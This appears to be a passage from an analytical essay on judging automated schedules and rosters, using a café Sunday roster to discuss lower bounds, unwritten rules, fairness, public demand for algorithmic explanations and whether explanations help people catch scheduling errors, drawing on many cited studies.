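People can sometimes show that a schedule is the best possible by comparing it with a *lower bound*, a figure that no valid schedule can beat. Suppose the manager wants the busiest worker to have as few Sundays as possible. Twelve Sundays divided among six people is two each, so no roster can bring the maximum below two. Roster A has a maximum of two, so it is the best possible on that measure, however it was made. Roster B is also optimal if the manager considers only the wage bill.

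For real timetables, the bound is often far from the best schedule anyone has found. *Educational Timetabling* lists results for 30 university problems from a 2019 competition. On one, the best known timetable has a penalty of 868, which equals the bound, so nobody can improve it. On another, the best known penalty is 118,038 and the bound is 5,728. The optimum could lie anywhere between those figures, and a person cannot tell where by looking at the timetable. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Curriculum-Based Course Timetabling with Continuity Across Semesters* (2026) reports runs that ended after eight hours with a gap of up to 58 per cent between the best timetable found and the bound. A large gap may mean that the timetable is poor or only that the bound is weak.

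Gippini Requeijo (2026), in *Improved upper bounds for five IHTC-2024 benchmark instances via exact reoptimization*, tested whether schedules that pass every check could still be improved. He took the best published schedule for each of the 60 problems from the hospital competition, kept every patient's admission day, room and operating theatre, and had a solver reassign the nurses. In nine cases the solver found the best nurse assignment and proved it was the best within three minutes. Four of those nine schedules already had an assignment that good, and five did not.

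The improvements were too small for any hospital to notice, at most 0.125 per cent of the total penalty. All nine cases were also small, with no more than 105 patients. For the other 51 problems, the solver could not prove within the time limit what the best assignment was. But the schedules it improved were the best on public record and broke no rules, and it found three of the five improvements in less than two seconds. A school or café that has received one valid schedule therefore has little reason to assume that it can't be improved.

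Another way to judge a schedule is to rank it against randomly made ones. *An alternative to the black box* (Taub and Pianykh, 2022) does this for simple scheduling strategies that a person could memorise. In one test of fitting 30-minute and 60-minute jobs into 45-minute slots, schedules from a short decision rule scored on average at the 93rd percentile. Anyone who has the rules and the objective can make this comparison without knowing how a schedule was made. But beating most random schedules is a weak test, because a Sunday roster at the 93rd percentile of the valid ones would still have about 19 million better alternatives.

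With both methods, a schedule is judged by its score, which depends on who set the penalties. In *A Goal Programming Model for Nurse Shift Scheduling Incorporating Flexible Constraints*, a study of one operating-room department, the head nurse alone set them. Changing her weights made no difference there, but only because the roster could meet all five goals at once.

Several rosters can also tie for the best score. *Exploiting problem structure in a genetic algorithm approach* (2008) examined 52 real data sets from three hospital wards and found that some had many optimal rosters, while others had few. When many rosters tie, who gets the bad week may depend on the solver's search order.

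### Rules that nobody wrote down

A checker tests only the rules people give it. The eleven comparisons in the Sunday example begin with Sundays 1 and 2, and both rosters put Ana on Sunday 1. If she also worked the last Sunday of the previous roster, she works two Sundays in a row, but every check still passes. Catching this requires a twelfth comparison and a copy of the old roster. The cap also applies to each roster separately, so four copies of Roster B in a row would all pass, even though Ana would work 16 Sundays over the 48 weeks and Carl would work four.

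Judging a nurse roster can require information that the roster doesn't contain. According to *Operational Research*, the second international nurse rostering competition added rules that link one rostering period to the next. A large British hospital described in *A Component Based Heuristic Search Method with Evolutionary Eliminations* (2009) scores each nurse's week partly by her preferences and the patterns she has worked recently, so that the same people do not always get the unpopular shifts. Someone with only this week's roster could count the nurses on each shift but could not work out that score.

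Checks also depend on correct data. *Educational Timetabling* describes a famous set of examination problems stored in files so fragile that one stray line break could turn a problem into a different one that still looked fine. Nine altered versions circulated, and a few researchers used them without realising. A timetable can pass every check and still solve the wrong problem, as happens in a café when somebody enters Eve's leave for the wrong week.

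One remedy is to infer the missing rules from old schedules. Kumar, Teso and De Raedt (2018), in *Automating Personnel Rostering by Learning Constraints Using Tensors*, say that finding the right rules is hard and laborious, and show that software can extract readable ones from example rosters. They generated their examples from known rules, which let them check whether the software recovered those rules. Real rosters, however, reflect habits as well as rules. If the café had used Roster B for years, the software might well extract a rule that Ana and Ben must work every third Sunday.

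People who know the workplace can notice a missing rule, but often only when they see a schedule that breaks it. Prenzel and Ringwelski (2012), in *Design of Human-computer Interfaces in Scheduling Applications*, observe that planners usually cannot say in advance how to weigh competing goals, and work out their preferences by looking at schedules the software produces. This supports judging by results, since a dispatcher can reject a bad route without knowing how the solver works.

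People can judge a schedule without knowing how it was made, but only for problems they have learned to recognize. The study *Nurse rostering* interviewed 24 nurses who make rosters at three hospital sites in Victoria, Australia. They had received no training for the task and were generally unaware of official guidelines on fatigue. A manager in that position might approve a roster with a dangerous run of night shifts because it looks like every other roster she has seen.

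### What Ana can see

Under Roster B, the manager sees that someone is behind the counter every Sunday, so from her point of view the software works. If the staff app shows each worker only her own shifts, Ana sees that she works Sundays 1, 4, 7 and 10. She can confirm that she never works two Sundays in a row and works no more than four in total, so the roster follows every rule that protects her.

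If she knows that six people share twelve Sundays, she can work out that the average is two and that she works twice that. She still cannot tell that Ben also works four Sundays or that Carl works only one.

*Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues, 2025) describes two standards of fairness that require different information. Under *proportionality*, each of $n$ people gets at least $1/n$ of the total, as she values it. She can test this knowing only her own share and the total. Under *envy-freeness*, nobody prefers another person's share to her own, so testing it requires seeing the other shares. For a burden such as Sunday work, proportionality means getting at most $1/n$ of the total. Ana can work out alone that her four Sundays exceed her equal share of two, but she has to see Carl's row of the schedule before she can envy him for working only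 one.

Two experiments suggest that if Ana does not complain, the manager has only weak evidence that the roster is fair. In *Hide, Not Seek* (Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues, 2022), 360 people played pirates dividing treasure and could keep their share or swap it for another. Some saw everything each pirate received. Others saw divisions in which up to two items were out of sight, either hidden by another pirate or lost at sea. People who saw divisions with hidden items asked to swap less often, even when swapping would have left them better off. The two groups also saw different kinds of division, so the hiding may not explain the whole difference.

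In the 2025 experiment, 150 people received similar treasure, and some were asked only whether their own share was acceptable. Those who saw everybody's share said yes more often than those who saw only their own. In the other study, people were more content when the shares were partly concealed. The two studies used different questions and imaginary treasure, and neither can be used to predict what a barista would say about her weekends. But in both, people's contentment varied with what they could see, so it is poor evidence of how the goods were divided.

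What a person can judge about the Sunday roster depends on what she has in front of her:

| Question | What answers it | Who is likely to have that |
|---|---|---|
| Is every Sunday covered? | The full roster | The manager |
| Does the roster keep the written rules? | The full roster, the rules, correct staff records and the previous roster | The manager, or an overseer who asks |
| Does Ana work more than an equal share? | Her own row, the size of the team and the number of Sundays | Ana and the manager |
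| Does Ana work more than Carl? | Both their rows | The manager, and Ana if the café posts the full roster |
| Could another roster do better? | The objective, and either a bound or a better roster | Whoever runs the solver |
| Is the uneven split justified? | What each worker needs or asked for | Each worker in part, and the manager if they have told her |

If the full roster were posted on the staff-room wall, Ana could answer the fourth question without any explanation of the software, but not the last one. For *Fairness and Decision-making in Collaborative Shift Scheduling Systems*, Uhde, Schlicker and colleagues (2020) interviewed three nurses at a retirement home and then surveyed 51 healthcare workers. One nurse described how upset colleagues get when they see that one person has one weekend off and another has three. When asked in general terms what makes a schedule fair, most of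 the 51 mentioned equal treatment.

Their answers changed when they judged specific conflicts in which two colleagues wanted the same day off. Decisions favoring the person with the greater need, such as a medical appointment, averaged 5.06 on a seven-point fairness scale, while those favoring the person who had recently had fewer wishes granted or weekends off averaged 4.57. If fairness depends on need, a count of Sundays cannot show that Roster A is fairer than Roster B. Ben and Ana have the same number of shifts in Roster B, but Ben may have asked to work Sundays because that is when his mother can look after his children, and Ana may have made no such request.

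## Do people want explanations from systems that work?

Eviden's argument rests partly on the claim that teachers who are happy with a timetable don't care how the software made it. Researchers have tested similar claims using diaries, surveys, experiments and citizens' juries, but seldom claims about scheduling software.

### Everyday software

The claim is well supported for software that people use every day at little risk. Bunt, Lount and Lauzon (2012), in *Are Explanations Always Important?*, studied "low-cost" intelligent software, such as search suggestions, where a poor result hardly matters. They interviewed 21 people and found that users could sometimes make sense of such software without an explanation, and that reading one seemed more trouble than it was worth. Another 14 people kept a diary of their daily use for two weeks and wanted an explanation in only 7 per cent of entries.

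That rate is an average over occasions, so everyone could still want an explanation now and then. A barista who wants an explanation for 7 per cent of their weekly rosters would want three or four explanations a year.

People who use software to learn something seem to want explanations more often. Putnam and Conati (2019), in *Exploring the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, studied a program that teaches students to solve constraint problems, which include timetabling. The program gave hints, and students could press a button to say what kind of explanation they would like. The eight students in the analysis responded to about half of their hints and declined an explanation in fewer than 20 per cent of those responses. Even if every ignored hint is counted as one they didn't want explained, they wanted an explanation for roughly 40 per cent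 of all hints. But they came from an artificial intelligence course, and the researchers had told them to try the button at least once.

Asking people whether they want an explanation can inflate the number who say yes. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) warns that people tend to accept an offered explanation because it appears to have no downside. In practice, an explanation takes time and attention, which put off the people Bunt and her co-authors interviewed. A survey therefore probably overstates how many people would read an explanation of their roster.

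Whether people want an explanation also depends on how surprising the result is. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), 33 students and academics read about household robots, rated how much each robot's behaviour surprised them, and said whether they wanted an explanation. The more surprised they were, the more likely they were to want one. A barista is presumably more likely to ask about an unexpected Sunday shift than about her usual Tuesday one. But her surprise also depends on what she can see. Ana sees only her own Sunday shifts, so she can't see that Carl works far fewer, which is the fact most likely to make her ask.

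People can also be wrong about whether an explanation would help them. According to *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026), people consider whether information will be useful, how it will make them feel, and whether it connects to something they already care about. They misjudge all three in predictable ways. Too much optimism, for example, makes them less inclined to look for information about risks. If few people ask for an explanation, that shows they expect little from it, but they may be mistaken.

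### Higher stakes and scarce goods

The largest set of experiments on this question, reported in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022), covers a much wider range of decisions. Its seven studies involved 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, 170 Americans read about twenty uses of AI and rated how important it was that each be explainable, "even if it performs accurately". The median rating was 2 out of 5 for organising pictures, 3 for political news reporting and 5 for reviewing parole. Ratings did not differ significantly between AI that made the decision and AI that only advised a person.

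Eviden's photo labeller is close to the bottom of the scale, which fits the popular argument, but most uses were rated higher. In two follow-up studies with representative samples of 258 people in the United States and 246 in Britain, the average rating across all uses was about 3.7, where 3 meant "moderately important".

People rated explanations as more important when the stakes were higher and when there was not enough of something for everyone. In the early studies almost every scarce good was also a high-stakes one, so Nussberger and her co-authors varied stakes and scarcity separately. They gave 84 people four versions of each of five decisions, including who gets a vaccine and which standby passengers get seats on a flight. High stakes raised the importance of an explanation by 0.85 points on the five-point scale, and scarcity raised it by 0.49. The effect of scarcity was about the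 same whether the stakes were high or low. Designers of allocation systems can therefore expect some demand for explanations even when each decision is minor.

Greater accuracy reduced that demand only slightly. Another 261 people rated the importance of an explanation for systems that were right 60, 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, and the average rating was at least 3.72 at every level. If people valued explanations only as protection against mistakes, the rating would probably have fallen much further, since a system that is right 90 per cent of the time makes a quarter as many mistakes as one that is right 60 per cent of the time.

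### When an explanation costs accuracy

People answer differently when they have to trade accuracy against explainability. In two further experiments, Nussberger and her co-authors gave participants a slider that ran from an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" to the reverse. The average position was on the accurate side in both, at −0.36 among 112 people and −0.32 among 1,344, where zero meant indifference. Each average was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from zero, so many people must have preferred the explainable side.

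High stakes and scarcity, which had made people value explanations more, now moved them slightly further toward accuracy. In the larger experiment (Study 3C), where each person saw only one combination of stakes and scarcity, the effects were very small, with standardised differences of 0.06 for stakes and 0.03 for scarcity. A difference of 0.06 means that a randomly chosen answer about a high-stakes case would favour accuracy more than one about a low-stakes case about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if stakes made no difference. In a supplementary experiment that did not mention how stakes and scarcity could vary, scarcity had no significant effect. It is safer to conclude that people generally lean toward accuracy than that they lean further toward it when stakes are high or resources are scarce.

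The researchers acknowledge that the word "mistakes" might also have inflated the appeal of accuracy, since participants read that a more accurate AI makes fewer mistakes.

*Citizens' juries* give people more time to think. A cross-section of the public hears from experts and discusses a question for several days before voting. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two five-day juries of 18 people each, in Manchester and Coventry. In four scenarios, jurors chose between three systems. One gave a full explanation but was less accurate than a human expert, one gave a partial explanation and was as accurate as the expert, and one gave no explanation but was more accurate than the expert.

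| Scenario | Full explanation, less accurate than an expert | Partial explanation, as accurate as an expert | No explanation, more accurate than an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 jurors | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Dealing with suspected offenders | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The unexplained system received 86 per cent of the votes on strokes and 92 per cent on kidneys, but only 25 per cent on recruitment and 22 per cent on criminal justice. The recruitment result is the least stable, because Manchester's jurors split evenly between the three systems while 14 of Coventry's 18 chose the middle one.

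Jurors gave practical reasons for these differences. A more accurate kidney match wastes fewer organs, whereas in recruitment there may be no single best candidate to identify. An explanation could also help a rejected applicant do better next time. By that reasoning, an explanation of why a barista has so many closing shifts is more useful if it also tells her how to get fewer.

Of the four scenarios, the kidney transplant is the closest to an allocation system, and the jurors' vote on it suggests that people will accept opacity even when a good is scarce and lives depend on it. One group of jurors compared the patient to a lottery winner, who needs to know that she has won but not the order in which the balls came out. The comparison leaves out the patients who are still waiting. Van der Veer and colleagues also acknowledge that the choice of witnesses may have affected the votes. Jurors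 heard from a kidney patient waiting for a donor and from a stroke support worker, but in the other two scenarios they heard from the professionals who would use the system.

British survey evidence seems to point the other way. *How do people feel about AI?* (Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, 2023) reports a late 2022 survey in which 4,010 adults chose the statement closest to their own view. The largest group, 31 per cent, said that humans should always make the decisions and be able to explain them. Another 22 per cent wanted an explanation every time, even if that made all AI decisions less accurate. Among people under 45, the most popular answer was that an explanation should sometimes be given at the expense of accuracy.

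NatCen, a British research organisation, reports the same 31 per cent as evidence that the public puts explainability first, and Global Government Forum's *License to build* reaches a similar conclusion about AI in public services. But the statement that the 31 per cent chose was also about who should decide, so some of them may mainly want a human in charge. The survey also asked about AI decisions in general, while the juries discussed particular decisions, and the jurors' answers depended on the decision.

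None of these trade-offs fits a roster well. A stroke diagnosis is right or wrong, and the patient who gives up an explanation benefits from the better accuracy. A roster that meets all its rules has no error rate. If a café spends $200 a week more on a rotation that everyone understands, the owner pays and the baristas get the explanation. Baristas asked to give up an explanation to save the owner $200 would probably answer differently from the people in the kidney vote. The comparison works better if the solver gives the baristas something they value themselves, such as more of the days off they request.

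### A barista called in at short notice

In an experiment reported in *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, Lee (2018) gave 228 Americans one short story each about a decision at work, such as one about shifts in a café. A manager made the decision in half of the stories, and an algorithm made it in the other half. Participants rated how fair the decision was from 1 to 7.

| Decision | Manager | Algorithm |
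|---|---|---|
| Assigning a factory worker to check a machine part | 6.21 | 5.90 |
| Calling a barista in to work | 3.96 | 3.61 |
| Choosing job applicants for interview | 5.78 | 4.20 |
| Evaluating a call-centre worker | 6.11 | 3.39 |

The difference between manager and algorithm was not statistically significant for the factory and the café, but it was large for hiring and evaluation, where participants often said that an algorithm lacks the intuition to judge people. Lee concludes that people see algorithms and managers as equally fair at "mechanical" tasks, which seems to support the view that nobody minds automated scheduling.

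But both scheduling scores are below 4, the middle of the scale. In the story, Riley has to come in to work at a few hours' notice because the café expects more customers. Most participants objected to the short notice, whether it came from the algorithm or the manager. Some added that an algorithm might lack information about how far Riley had to travel or how much he had already worked that week. People can therefore consider an algorithm as fair as a manager while considering both unfair.

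Trust scores follow the same pattern, at 3.29 for the algorithm and 3.66 for the manager. Yet when Lee asked 21 people in a pilot test which would do the scheduling better, they leaned slightly toward the algorithm. People can evidently believe that software is good at scheduling and still think it unfair to the workers it schedules.

The finding of equal fairness is also uncertain. With about 28 people in each group, the scores are consistent with a true difference anywhere between about half a point in the algorithm's favour and 1.3 points in the manager's. Lee varied only who made the decision and gave no explanation in either case, so the experiment cannot show whether an explanation would have helped. A reason such as "two people called in sick" might have made the short notice more acceptable, whether it came from the manager or the software.

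### What job seekers choose

In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) studied how job seekers weigh performance and explanation in hiring systems. They showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of systems each and asked which system in each pair they would rather face. The systems varied at random in six features, including how often they wrongly rejected qualified applicants.

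Offering a "meaningful explanation" raised the chance that these applicants chose a system by 12.8 percentage points, averaged over all the other features. The right to have a human review a rejection raised it by 15.6 points, and an independent check for bias by 6.8. Involving a human in the decision raised it by 27.2 points. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30 to 10 per cent raised it by 28.5 points, more than twice the effect of an explanation.

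People valued the explanation about as much when the system wrongly rejected 10 per cent of qualified applicants as when it wrongly rejected 30 per cent. Any difference was smaller than five percentage points, the minimum the researchers had decided in advance would count. This fits the earlier finding that people rate explanations as important at every level of accuracy, and it makes it harder to argue that they want explanations only to catch mistakes.

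The experiment does not settle the matter. Wang and colleagues consider the right to a review the clearest test, because a review, unlike an explanation alone, can overturn a wrong decision. The value of a review did not rise with the error rate either, but they add that applicants may doubt that reviews work in a system full of errors, or may take the offer of one as a sign that the system is better than its stated error rate. Even the best system in the experiment wrongly rejected one qualified applicant in ten, so nobody chose between explained and unexplained versions of a system that made no mistakes, which is the situation the popular argument is about.

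### What preferences can settle

All these studies except the diary rely mainly on what people say about a system, often an imaginary one, and people may behave differently when they have to use it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) builds on an earlier experiment in which people were more willing to use a forecasting model if they could adjust its predictions slightly. Showing people how an interpretable model reached its predictions had a much weaker effect. They were only modestly more willing to choose it, and the increase was not statistically significant. If this carries over to rosters, letting baristas swap shifts may do more to win them over than showing them a chart of how the software weighs their requests.

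Behaviour can also be a poor sign of acceptance, especially when people have little choice. Among the job seekers, the intention to apply to employers that use AI in hiring averaged 3.24 out of 5, but the belief that such hiring is legitimate averaged 2.85. Some people were willing to apply through a process they did not consider legitimate. Similarly, a barista may keep turning up for her shifts because she accepts the roster or because she needs the money.

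It also matters whose preferences researchers measure. A person who looks up an explanation of a search suggestion is both the user and the person affected, so she can weigh the effort against the benefit herself. With a roster, the manager may decide that explanations are not worth the trouble, even though the baristas are the ones who would benefit.

In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) tested how well people can judge what others would accept. Their first two studies involved 2,449 people in the United States and Britain, some of whom were claiming welfare benefits. Participants read about AI programs that would decide claims faster than public servants but wrongly reject more people. Some rated their own preference from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI), while others gave the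 rating they thought a person in the opposite position (claimant or non-claimant) would give.

Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to accept the AI, by an average of 5.9 points in the American study and 5.7 in the British one. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 points in the American study and 4.2 in the British one, even though the British participants could earn a small bonus for accurate guesses. British claimants estimated non-claimants' willingness almost exactly, but American claimants underestimated it by 4.8 points.

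These differences are small on a 100-point scale, and the studies were about speed and wrongful rejections, not explanations. But they show how an average can hide the views of the people most affected. About 21 per cent of the Americans who answered for themselves were claimants, so a government that followed the overall average would mostly be following non-claimants. With a gap of 5.9 points between the two groups, that average would be about 1.2 points from the non-claimants' average and 4.7 from the claimants'.

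Dong and colleagues repeated the comparison with 800 Americans who chose between pairs of AI programs. Non-claimants again misjudged claimants, this time by overestimating how much claimants cared about both speed and accuracy. In the British study, non-claimants who had claimed other benefits before or who knew current claimants were not detectably better at guessing claimants' preferences. So although a café manager may know her staff better than the average taxpayer knows welfare claimants, she should probably ask her baristas whether they would like an explanation.

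Knowing people's preferences, even accurately, doesn't settle what a system should provide. Van der Veer and her co-authors argue from the jury votes that a rule entitling people to an explanation of every AI decision may conflict with citizens' preferences and best interests, and that policy should differ by field. The votes support flexibility about which system a hospital buys, since it has to choose one for everybody. They are weaker grounds for refusing an explanation to a particular patient, because 13 of the 36 jurors in the kidney scenario still thought it very or fairly important for an individual to receive one. If a hospital can explain a decision without making the system less accurate, it can offer the explanation to the people who want it.

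Giving explanations on request is less work when few people ask. If each of a café's ten baristas asked about 7 per cent of her weekly rosters, the manager would answer about 36 questions a year, or fewer than one a week. The diary result is therefore a good reason not to print an explanation beside every shift, but it does little to justify refusing one to a barista who asks.

People's preference for a practice also doesn't justify it. If nine baristas are happy with the roster but the tenth works every Sunday, their approval doesn't make her schedule fair. Similarly, even if all the staff wanted full explanations, that wouldn't entitle them to read about a colleague's medical appointments. No survey can answer whether the tenth barista is owed reasons she never asks for, because that is a moral question. And if the café explains shifts only on request, she won't ask until she suspects something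 is wrong.

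## Does explaining a schedule help people catch its mistakes?

An explanation can satisfy a barista without helping anyone notice that the roster is wrong. Whether it helps seems to depend on what it describes. Cegarra and Hoc (2008) examined this for factory production schedules in *The Role of Algorithm and Result Comprehensibility of Automated Scheduling on Complacency*. A common proposal is to have software build these schedules and people repair them only when something changes. The danger is *complacency*, in which even experts who know a machine's limits adopt its proposals without questioning them.

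Cegarra and Hoc distinguish between comprehensible results and comprehensible algorithms. A result is comprehensible if the screen shows the schedule in the way a scheduler expects. An algorithm is comprehensible if it is simple enough not to hide important constraints. They found that people needed comprehensible results to reschedule well, and that such results also limited complacency. Comprehensible algorithms led to poor performance because understanding them took too much effort.

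A schedule's layout affects how easily people notice a problem. In the café's Roster B, Ana and Ben work four Sundays each, while the other four workers work one each. A manager would notice this at once if the roster were listed by worker, but when listed by date it looks like any other roster. The finding is a reason not to make people study the solver's search, but a weak reason to withhold the rules and the objective, which are much shorter.

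De Landtsheer, Delannay and Ponsard, who worked on rosters for hospital doctors, seem to disagree, since they list understanding the algorithm as one of the things that make users accept a roster. But accepting a roster is different from catching its mistakes, and an explanation that makes doctors more willing to accept a roster could also make them less likely to question it.

### When checking is worth the effort

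*Overreliance* means going along with a computer's suggestion even though it is wrong. In earlier experiments, explanations mostly failed to reduce it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suggest that this was because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. In one earlier experiment, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the explanation was a list of ingredients whose calories they had to guess and add up. On this account, people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, and often decide that checking isn't worth it.

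Vasconcelos and her co-authors tested whether explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes in five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, close to the 83.5 per cent that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

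In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit, but in the largest mazes, on a 50-by-50 grid, people who could see the path did so less often. Spelling out the path in words ("left, up, right") was no better than giving no explanation. Another version turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

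A roster for twelve Sundays, like a small maze, is easy to check, since anyone can compare it with the written rules in minutes. In a hospital's monthly roster, a red mark on each shift that breaks a rest rule would probably help, much as the blue path did. Explanations should help most where redoing the work is hardest, as with a claim that no better roster exists. People can't compare millions of rosters, but anyone can quickly check a lower bound, such as the café's minimum of two Sundays for the busiest worker.

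The mazes were easier to check than real schedules because every wrong suggestion came with a visible error. Scheduling software can't mark a mistake in red if it is missing the relevant rule, as with the café's two trainees. The mazes also had one right answer and low stakes, and Vasconcelos and her co-authors do not know whether their results hold elsewhere.

The same reasoning suggests why a manager might not check a roster even when somebody should. Suppose one roster in twenty contains a mistake that would cost her $60, and checking a roster takes ten minutes of her time, worth $4. Checking saves her $3 on average, so she is better off trusting the software. If a clearer layout cuts the check to two minutes, worth 80 cents, she is better off checking. If the same mistake also costs a barista $100, even the ten-minute check is worth doing, because it saves the two of them $8 on average,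 but the manager's share of that is still only $3, less than her time is worth.

People can also avoid overreliance by doing more of the work themselves. In *Incorporating user control in automated interactive scheduling systems*, Huh, Pollack and colleagues (2010) asked people to schedule clinic appointments with a working prototype, varying the number of patients and how much control the user had. Full control made people less efficient as the number of patients grew, but they still preferred it. Giving users that control may therefore make scheduling less efficient in a large clinic, and their preference for it isn't evidence that they made fewer mistakes.

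### Solving the problem again

Ana asks why she works four Sundays rather than, say, two. In a user study reported in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), people often asked why a plan did one thing rather than another. As in the degree-planning example, the manager can add a rule that Ana works at most two Sundays and run the solver again.

Here another valid roster would cost the same. Carl could take Ana's shift on Sunday 7 and Dina could take Ana's shift on Sunday 10, and nobody would work two Sundays in a row. So neither the rules nor the wage bill required Ana to work four Sundays. A manager who wants a more even roster now knows she has to add that aim to the objective or the rules.

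Lera-Leri and colleagues distinguish three possible outcomes when someone proposes an alternative:

| What the solver finds | What the manager can tell Ana |
|---|---|
| A valid roster that is at least as good | Nothing in the model required her four Sundays |
| Valid rosters, but all of them worse | She could work two Sundays, at a price |
| No valid roster | The rules do not allow it |

Suppose Ana and Ben each cost $100 a Sunday and the other four each cost $120. Roster B then costs $1,280 for the twelve Sundays, the lowest possible total. If Ana works only two, the solver's best roster costs $1,320. Lera-Leri and colleagues would explain why the cheaper roster is ruled out, but they deliberately leave out the $40 difference because they consider numerical comparisons undesirable in explanations. That seems a mistake when the person asking can change the roster, since a manager might gladly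 pay an extra $40 but not $4,000.

*Why Not?* (2026) describes software that explains satellite schedules. To show why a satellite takes one image and not another, the software excludes the first image, requires the second, solves the schedule again and reports the difference in value. It also lists the limits the schedule has reached, such as full onboard storage.

Solving again addresses only the question somebody asked; Ben still works four Sundays in the new roster because nobody asked about him. It also doesn't explain why the solver returned Roster B rather than another roster that cost the same. The new run uses the same data, so if the staff records wrongly list Carl as never free on Sundays, the solver will never assign him as a replacement, and Ana will get a misleading answer.

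Somebody also has to translate the question into a condition. *Exploiting Constraint Reasoning to Build Graphical Explanations for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2025) does this for project schedules, where a request to finish activity 24 before time 41 becomes one extra constraint. Lera-Leri and colleagues list ten kinds of question for their degree planner, all about which subjects a student takes and when. A question like "Is my roster fair?" could not be added to such a list until somebody decided how to measure fairness.

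### Finding the rules that conflict

When no valid roster exists, it is useful to know which rules prevent one. Software can find a minimal set of conflicting rules, in which removing any one rule would leave the others compatible. Suppose the café's staff propose that nobody should work more than one of the twelve Sundays. Six people could then cover only six Sundays, so the cap conflicts with the rule that someone must work every Sunday. The ban on consecutive Sundays is not part of this conflict, so dropping it would not help.

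That is the shortest form of the conflict, but the software may return a longer one. Suppose it lists the cap for everyone except Ana, together with the bans on working both Sundays 1 and 2, both Sundays 3 and 4, and so on. The other five people can cover five Sundays, which leaves seven for Ana. The bans divide the Sundays into six pairs, so she must work both Sundays in at least one pair. These rules do conflict, and removing any one of them would resolve this particular conflict. But a manager who read the list might drop the ban on consecutive Sundays and find that the roster was still impossible.

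The shorter conflict involves 13 individual checks (seven Sundays to cover and six caps), and the longer one involves 23. The shorter one has 792 versions, because any seven of the twelve Sundays produce the same conflict. A useful explanation would therefore group the checks and show that there are more Sundays than people allowed to work them. Lera-Leri and colleagues note that the number of such conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of constraints, and that finding the smallest takes a lot of computation. They use a commercial solver that quickly finds one conflict, which in practice is usually the smallest.

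A conflict can help someone catch a mistake. In one of their examples, a student on a six-semester degree that starts in autumn asks why she can't take Programming Fundamentals in semester 4. She has to take it before either of two courses that run only in spring, so she couldn't take either until semester 6. But she needs one of them before a compulsory course on operating systems, which runs only in autumn, and her last autumn is semester 5. She can check each step against the university's prospectus. If the prospectus shows that one of the spring courses now runs in autumn too, she has found an error in the planner's data without knowing anything about the solver.

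Explaining a schedule helps people catch a mistake only if the explanation includes the faulty fact. *Modeling and Explaining an Industrial Workforce Allocation and Scheduling Problem*, by Bleukx, Boumazouza and colleagues, describes scheduling software for teams that move aircraft parts around a factory. When bad weather or an absence disrupts the day's schedule, the software shows the planner a small set of tasks that the available teams cannot all carry out. It treats its records of which teams are qualified for which tasks as correct, so it leaves them out of the explanation. This keeps explanations short, but if the records wrongly list a team as unqualified to drive a certain truck, the planner sees a shortage of teams and not the error that caused it.

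In simulated disruptions, the conflicts were short enough to read, averaging four or five constraints. Searching for the smallest conflict took 2.1 seconds on average but timed out in about 6 per cent of cases. Searching for any conflict with no unnecessary constraints took 1.1 seconds, almost never timed out, and gave explanations that were barely longer.

An explanation can show why a schedule fails without showing how to repair it. Bleukx and colleagues warn that a planner who resolves one conflict at a time may drop more tasks than necessary. With start times fixed, even the best choice of tasks to drop removed an average of 6.3 per disruption. When the solver could also reschedule tasks, it dropped only about one.

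Explaining a conflict between rules in prose can introduce mistakes. Lera-Leri and colleagues found that a language model's explanations may include false claims that an alternative is impossible, or mention constraints without showing which ones matter. When they gave the model a map of how the conflicting rules were connected, its explanations included more of the relevant reasons and had fewer errors. A careful design would still show the rules next to the text so that readers could compare them.

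### Tests with people who make or work the schedules

Leigh, Letsios and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence in *Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation*. They gave 28 employees of Terranova, a software company that serves utilities, faulty or inefficient work schedules to repair. Each person did half of the questions by hand and half with a tool that explained what was wrong with a schedule, such as a worker who lacked a required skill or a job that somebody else could do sooner. People got 54 per cent of answers right by hand and 74 per cent with the tool. The median time per question fell from 368 seconds by hand to 71 with the tool.

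These gains are large, but the explanations may not account for all of them. The tool also suggested improvements, so participants could choose one without understanding the problem. And Leigh and colleagues counted a schedule as correct if it passed the tool's own checks, which favored participants who had the tool.

On one question, the tool recommended a suboptimal schedule, and everyone who used it gave an answer that was optimal only by the tool's standards. On another, the tool led people in a circle because a job needed two instruments held by different workers, and only 29 per cent of respondents gave a correct schedule. The tool helped people find mistakes it could detect, but there is little sign that it helped them notice the tool's own mistakes.

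A true explanation can support a poor schedule. Leigh and colleagues' tool judges whether a schedule is efficient by checking whether moving one job, or swapping two, would help. Suppose one technician has four three-hour jobs and another has two five-hour jobs, so the longer day is twelve hours. Moving any one job would leave one of them with more than twelve hours of work, and so would swapping a three-hour job for a five-hour one. The tool could truthfully report that no such move or swap would help. But if the technicians traded two three-hour jobs for one five-hour job, each would work eleven hours.

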